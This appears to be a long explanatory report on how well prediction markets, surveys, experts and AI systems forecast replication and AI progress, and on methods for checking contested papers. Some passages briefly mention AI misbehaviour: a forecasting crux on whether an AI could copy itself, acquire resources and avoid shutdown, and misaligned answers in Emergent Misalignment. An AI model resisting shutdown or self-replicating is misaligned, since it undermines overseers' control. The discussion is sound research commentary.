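In four large replication projects in psychology, economics and social science, volunteers, mostly academics, predicted the results before anyone knew them. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled their forecasts for 103 findings. The forecasters could read the original papers and the replication plans. They first completed a survey, giving each finding a probability of replicating, and then traded contracts on the findings for ten days to two weeks. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise, and the organisers exchanged tokens for money at the end. A trader who gives a finding an 80% chance expects to profit from buying at any price below 0.80 tokens, so the final price is roughly the group's probability.

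In the table, a forecast counts as right if it gave at least 50% to a finding that replicated, or less than 50% to one that did not.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
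| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Both the markets and the surveys were informative, since always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time. Market prices had a 0.58 correlation with the replication outcomes, and survey averages had a 0.56 correlation. But in economics, the markets did no better than assuming every finding would replicate, and forecasters overall were too optimistic.

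Low market prices were much more informative than high ones. Prices implied less than a 50% chance of replication for 31 findings, and 28 of those failed. They implied at least an even chance for the other 72, and only 47 of those replicated. Low prices were therefore almost nine times as common among findings that failed as among those that replicated, while high prices were only twice as common among findings that replicated as among those that failed. Gordon and colleagues note that some replications in the two oldest projects may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make high prices look less accurate than they were.

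Much of the forecasters' information was available in the original studies' P values. Findings with an original P value of 0.005 or lower replicated 74% of the time, and the others 28% of the time. Using that threshold alone to predict the outcomes would have been right for 75 of the 103 findings, as many as the markets. Market prices were still more closely correlated with the outcomes than the threshold was (0.58 compared with 0.46), so the traders added some information that the threshold did not capture.

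Trading did not visibly improve accuracy in a later study of COVID-19 preprints. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues report that each market opened at a price based on the claim's P value. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%. With only about 30 replications, that is a difference of two claims, but the result suggests that a claim's P value is a reasonable substitute for a panel of experts.

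Researchers were no better at predicting whether famous findings would replicate. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers classic psychology findings with a median of 1,039 citations. Market participants expected 70% of the findings to replicate, and 57% did. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes. Survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.26, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

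### SCORE's human and machine forecasts

Two teams in SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets, while repliCATS held structured group discussions of each claim and combined the participants' estimates mathematically. About half of the findings in SCORE replicated, but *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, a gap of about two claims. Either team's forecasts would typically have ranked a claim that replicated above one that did not 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

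The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% and 78%, based on each team's best-performing metric. The medians are a fairer guide, because choosing the best of several metrics after seeing the results favours those that did well by chance.

SCORE's algorithms did worse than its human judges. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems built to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems reproduced the spread of human opinion moderately well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. This was disappointing because a talk at the Metascience 2019 conference had reported that a different AI model predicted replication as accurately as prediction markets.

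The Center for Open Science then ran an open contest for algorithms, judged by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if a claim replicated, 0 if it failed). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat that score on 132 claims. In the second, all 15 teams beat it on 130 new claims, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the teams' median accuracy in that round was 63%, compared with 55% for predicting that every claim would replicate.

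Only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline in the third round, which had 41 claims from research on health behaviour. Even so, 61% of the claims the algorithms rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. These figures use each team's best model, so they somewhat overstate how well the algorithms did. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on these tools.

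### Why journals published findings that experts doubted

Journals published many findings that other researchers would bet against, partly because market prices were a limited guide to which findings would fail. Nearly half of the findings that failed to replicate had prices of at least 50%. If the journals had rejected every finding with a price below 50%, they would have published 72 of the 103. The replication rate would have risen substantially, from 49% to 65%, but about a third of the published findings would still have failed.

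Forecasters also had advantages over reviewers. An average of 48 people traded on each finding in the first round of Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets, while a journal usually assigns two or three referees to a paper. Forecasters knew how large the replication would be. Some had years of hindsight, since the bets on psychology papers from 2008 took place in 2012 and 2014, after many psychologists had begun to doubt their field's methods.

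A market pays only for being right about whether a result will hold, whereas journal referees also reward interest and novelty. In AI research, for example, The New York Times (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell tried to replicate a paper and could not match its results, and that a journal rejected the replication for lacking novelty. Journals could find out how much referees already know by asking them for the probability that a paper's main result will replicate and scoring their answers later.

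In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's comparison, the papers that researchers bet against in these markets were cited more than the others. A reader choosing between social science papers would therefore have done better to ask a few dozen researchers privately for probabilities than to count citations.

### The 2022 tournament on AI and other risks

Forecasts of AI progress are harder to score, because there are fewer outcomes and they take longer to arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on risks such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, or superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

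The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The first three rows cover language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
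| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than expected at many things at once, so the four outcomes are closer to one independent observation than to four.

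The experts may also have done better simply because they expected more technological change. The same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

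Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. A forecaster with a strong reputation therefore needs to do better than extending the trend, and few participants did so on these questions.

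Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had a correlation close to zero with their estimates of each long-term risk. It therefore did not reveal whose views on those risks to trust, which the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and people who don't can both point to good forecasters who share their view. More questions come due in 2030, including one on whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

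### One-year forecasts of AI progress

A later survey asked 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts, to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
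| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

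These forecasts of test scores were much better than those from 2022, but they were made only one year ahead. Half the respondents thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates forecast the test scores very slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. A good one-year forecast of test scores is therefore little evidence about who is right on when AI will transform the world, just as AI 2027's early successes are little evidence about its later claims.

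The respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the revenue the companies earned and more than three times the actual level of public concern. Forecasts of AI's social effects, which policymakers often need most, may be less reliable than forecasts of what AI can do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 researchers gave AI an even chance of matching people at translation by 2024 and at writing school essays by 2026. The translation date was about right, but language models could write good school essays by 2023. The largest miss was in mathematics, where the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2060, and it was doing so by 2026.

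The researchers' longer forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of fully automating every occupation only by 2116. The gap of nearly 70 years is hard to explain. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. These answers show what AI researchers believed, but they vary too much to establish when such systems will arrive.

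*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel, LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to the second survey from 277 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the eighth survey, presented in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from an earlier wave for the first time. It also asked about near-term progress on METR's time horizons. Short-range questions like that one will let the institute score panellists long before their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence arrive.

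### Whether reputation predicted accuracy

The best direct test comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect effort in an experiment. Neither citations nor academic rank was correlated with accuracy. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, so averaging their forecasts would have worked far better than relying on the most eminent academics.

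Similarly, Marcoci and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants who judged the COVID-19 preprints. In political forecasting, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that experts who received more media attention tended to be less accurate. Some knowledge clearly helps, because educated members of the public did much worse than both groups in the 2022 tournament. But beyond basic competence, higher standing seems to add little accuracy.

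The evidence on AI forecasts is thinner. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the tournament compares experts with superforecasters, but not highly cited experts with less cited ones. Epoch AI describes its survey respondents as fairly junior and compares them by their timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third of 421 in that survey, but this is only one person's result. Gordon and colleagues did not compare forecasters by publications or seniority either.

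They did find that the variation in a forecaster's answers can be a useful sign of skill. People who can tell strong findings from weak ones should give them more widely differing probabilities than people who cannot. Giving more weight to forecasters whose answers varied more reduced the survey's average error from 0.422 to 0.407. The gain is small, but the method requires no data beyond the forecasts.

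### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The ten AI systems were the best of 274, so some may have been lucky. Four of the professionals each beat every AI system.

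A second comparison gave a similar result. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, a forecasting company with an interest in the answer, objected to calling those predictions bullish in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July the institute had concluded that AI and superforecasters were probably level, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

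AI forecasts give readers an alternative to reputation for some claims. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A legislator's adviser can now turn a paper's prediction into a dated question and ask several AI systems for a probability. The answers would help assess only the prediction, because an AI system could rightly expect an event for reasons unrelated to the paper's argument.

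Success on ordinary forecasting questions does not guarantee success on the claims that matter most in AI policy. Many of these claims are conditional, such as a forecast of how much a law would reduce the risk of an accident if a government passed it. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still need to test. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because if the government never passes the law, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

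## Methods for checking contested papers

Bets and forecasts can suggest that a paper is wrong, but they don't show where the fault is. Finding the fault requires checking the paper itself, and the methods for this differ in how much work they take and which level of correctness they test.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every definition and step is explicit. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. This tests the derivation more thoroughly than any referee could. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years, but AI systems can now do much of the work.

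Lean checks that a proof is correct, but not that the statement it proves is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

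In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that the pure form of quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the company's first formal statement was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

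The committee's other work also needed human judgement. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written one. They later reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. The committee held back the material while it worked, including 1,147 pages that mathematicians were pressing it to publish, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). On 25 November it released everything it still held and marked each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can be published with an account of what it establishes.

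On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases (13%), according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Readers of a paper with Lean code should therefore check which theorem the code proves.

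Checking a formal proof can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the mathematician who writes the Xena blog had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Running the code can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the same mathematician ran out of memory trying to check it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

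A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written version. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers who want to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, though people can still check a particular paper.

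Some mathematicians think checking by computer misses the point of a proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only when people have read, criticised and used it, and that too many unread proofs use up the attention this requires. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is far more reliable than a conference for judging validity, although the part that decides whether a proof is valid has had at least one bug. The Yang–Mills case supports the demand for understanding, because only people who understood the theorem could see that it was too weak.

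Machine checking would often have little benefit for AI safety papers. For example, Lean could not have settled the dispute over the power-seeking theorems, because the disagreement was about what the theorems imply for real AI systems.

### Paid error-hunting

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern that started in February 2024, applies the idea to highly cited papers, beginning with psychology and other social sciences. An expert uses a paper's text, data and code to check its derivations and reproduce its results, but does not collect new data.

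Malte Elson, who helps run the project, described the payments in a column quoted on Slashdot. Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs a paper and a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds nothing serious. The university provided 250,000 francs over four years, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*. That is 2,500 francs (about $2,900) for each of the 100 papers the project hoped to cover.

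For the first review, the psychologist Russell Poldrack checked a literature review by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Poldrack found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which changed the results. He had checked only 10% of the papers the review covered. Wessel then had trainees recheck all of them, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel estimated from a simulation that there is a 96% chance that at least one error remains in the data, as Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports. A paper with a clean review is therefore less likely to contain serious errors, but it may still contain mistakes.

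Elson told the statistician Andrew Gelman that ERROR had published four reviews by July 2025, and that one found a major error affecting a core conclusion (*The ERROR project*, Gelman, 2025). With so few papers, the 95% interval for the rate of such errors runs from about 1% to 81%. The sample is also selective, because authors must consent to a review, and those who doubt their own data are probably less likely to agree.

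The main difficulty has been finding people to do the work. At four reviews in 17 months, ERROR would produce about 11 in four years. In April 2026, Science ran an article headed "Cash isn't enough to get scientists to spot errors, project finds", which reported that ERROR was now also offering reviewers a publication. According to Elson, Hussey and colleagues in *ERЯOR*, one of the project's aims is to find out whether the benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of grants for work that builds on flawed research, but four reviews are too few to determine this.

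The case for bounties may be stronger in AI, where one mistaken formula can influence expensive decisions. Czech and colleagues estimated that a common method of fitting scaling laws could waste $1.4 million on training a single model, enough to pay for more than 480 reviews at ERROR's planned cost. ERROR has applied for funding to extend its work to AI research. Cheap AI error checkers could direct its paid reviewers to the most suspicious passages.

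### Refutations and critiques

Researchers who find a serious fault in a conference paper have few ways to tell the paper's readers. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences set up a "refutations and critiques" track, where reviewers would assess papers that challenge earlier ones. A published critique can address any level of correctness except the accuracy of a prediction that is not yet due.

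*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), by Schaeffer and other researchers, re-examined a paper on min-p, a way of choosing each next word when a language model writes. ICLR 2025 had selected the original paper for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. Schaeffer and his colleagues reanalysed its human ratings and found missing data and incorrect statistical tests. After they corrected these, min-p no longer produced better or more varied text than the standard methods. The original paper had also given figures to show that popular software projects used min-p widely, but its authors removed them when the critics could not substantiate them.

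No leading AI conference appears to have adopted the proposal. Conferences are already short of reviewers, and a critique can take longer to assess than an ordinary paper because the reviewer has to understand both the critique and the work it criticises. Researchers might also attack famous papers to get noticed, or avoid criticising people who could later review their work. Opponents can add that critics can already publish in the main track, on blogs and in public comments on OpenReview.

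These alternatives have weaknesses. A journal rejected Melanie Mitchell's failed replication for lacking novelty, and ordinary conference reviewers may apply the same standard. Blog posts avoid that problem, but nobody has to review them, and critiques can also be badly wrong. For example, İlter's first audit of fabricated citations overstated the rate more than a hundredfold. A good track would therefore need to publish the original authors' replies and correct faulty critiques as readily as faulty papers.

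*Peer Review*, a journal announced in 2026 for critiques of articles in other journals, uses a lighter form of review. It limits critiques to 2,500 words and asks one editor or expert whether each is coherent, serious and reasonable enough to deserve attention, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Peer Review* (2026). This would be quick, but acceptance would be weak evidence that a critique is right.

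### Evaluation outside journals

The Unjournal, a non-profit, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mostly in economics and social science. Evaluators write reports and give ratings with ranges to show their uncertainty. The Unjournal publishes both, along with any reply from the authors, but does not accept or reject papers. According to a comment under Gelman's post, it aims to pay an average of $450 per evaluator, so two evaluations would cost about $900.

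The Unjournal's reports cover a paper's methods and whether the evidence supports its claims. But two evaluators may disagree as much as two conference reviewers do, and evaluators rarely have time to rerun an analysis. Nobody seems to have tested whether the Unjournal's ratings predict which results will replicate.

LessWrong has a cheaper method that relies on volunteers. In its annual review, members write reviews of posts that are at least a year old and vote on which have lasting value. By then, other people may have tried an idea, found a mistake or seen a forecast fail. Authors sometimes review their own posts and say what they would change.

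The forum publishes both the results of this vote and the points each post received when it was new, so anyone can compare them. But posts need votes to pass the first stage of the review, so most posts in the final vote were already popular, and this narrow range would weaken any correlation between early and late votes. A low correlation also would not show that the later votes are more accurate, because many of the same people vote both times, and they can value a post for its influence even if it is wrong. Comparing both sets of votes with later replications or settled forecasts would be a better test of accuracy.

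### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree on evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people over about eight weeks. Those concerned about AI, all experts in the field, put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

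The two groups discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions answerable by 2030 that would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point.

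The sceptics' low initial estimate explains part of this. If they considered such a finding ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, it would raise their estimate from 0.12% to about 1.2%. To reach 20%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. A single test of an AI system is unlikely to provide evidence that strong about an event decades away.

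Neither side moved far towards the other during the project. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do severe harm, not only whether it could.

The project did not settle the argument, but this result is still useful. If weeks of discussion between well-informed people barely change their estimates, a reader should not expect one more paper to do so. But the method is expensive, and the 22 participants may not represent everyone who shares their views. It also depends on both sides being honest about what would change their minds.

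### Tests stated in advance

Researchers can also state in advance what result would count against a claim. Registered reports require this, and journals publish them whatever the outcome. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

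Setting the test in advance also matters in AI research. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the model gave misaligned answers much less often on the questions set in advance than on the eight selected ones. The lower rate is a better guide to how the model usually behaves.

A test is only useful if the claim could easily have failed it. Suppose a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 predicts that AI test scores will rise next year. If the chance of a rise is 95% when the forecaster is right about 2030 and 90% when the forecaster is wrong, a rise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence for the forecast. A prediction with chances of 60% and 15% would have a ratio of 4. Turner's prediction about reward-seeking is a good example of a risky test because it specifies the kind of training, the behaviour and a threshold of 70%.

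Writing down such a test takes almost no effort, but an author can evade it in many ways, such as choosing vague terms, deciding afterwards that the test was unfair, or drawing a broad conclusion from passing a narrow test. It is therefore best if a critic agrees to the test in advance and someone else judges the outcome.

### Which levels the methods cover

In the table, "yes" means that the method can settle the question in favourable cases, and "opinion" means that it produces only informed judgements.

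| Method | Derivation | Result | Headline claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI error checkers | Partly | Rarely | No | No |
| Paid error-hunting | Partly | Yes, by reproduction | Partly | No |
| Published critiques | Partly | Yes, if critics rerun the work | Partly | No |
| Public paid evaluation | Partly | Rarely | Opinion | Opinion |
| Retrospective review | Rarely | Partly | Opinion | Partly |
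| Prediction markets | No | Opinion | No | Opinion |
| Adversarial collaboration | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Tests stated in advance | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, once due |

Only the headline claim column has no "yes". Whether a claim follows from a result depends on how closely the theorem, benchmark or experiment resembles the situation the claim is about, and no program or replication can settle that. Most disputes over famous AI safety papers are about whether the claim follows from the result.

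### A procedure for readers without specialist training

A reader who has an hour and no specialist training can still check a good deal.

1. **Compare the claim with the result.** Write down the headline claim in one sentence, then find the sentence in the paper that states exactly what the authors proved or measured. List every difference, such as "optimal agents" in one and "advanced AI" in the other.
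2. **Search for trouble.** Look up the title together with "critique", "replication" and "withdrawn". Read the most detailed objection and the authors' reply, and note which points the authors concede.
3. **Look for independent tests.** Find out whether anyone outside the original team has repeated the work with new data or new models. Two successful attempts are worth more than hundreds of passing citations. If the data are secret, nobody can have checked them.
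4. **Ask what a check covered.** If a computer verified a proof, find out who confirmed that it proves the advertised theorem. If experts reviewed a report, find out whether they read the part that supports the claim.
5. **Ask what would count against the claim.** If neither the authors nor their supporters can name a result that would change their minds, more confirming examples should not raise your confidence much.
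6. **Judge the prediction separately.** Turn it into a question with a date, and compare forecasts from several people or AI systems that have good records. Do not treat a high probability as support for the paper's argument.
7. **Find the gap that matters most to your decision.** Choose the difference from step 1 that would do the most damage if the authors were wrong about it, and put that one question to a competent person outside the authors' circle.
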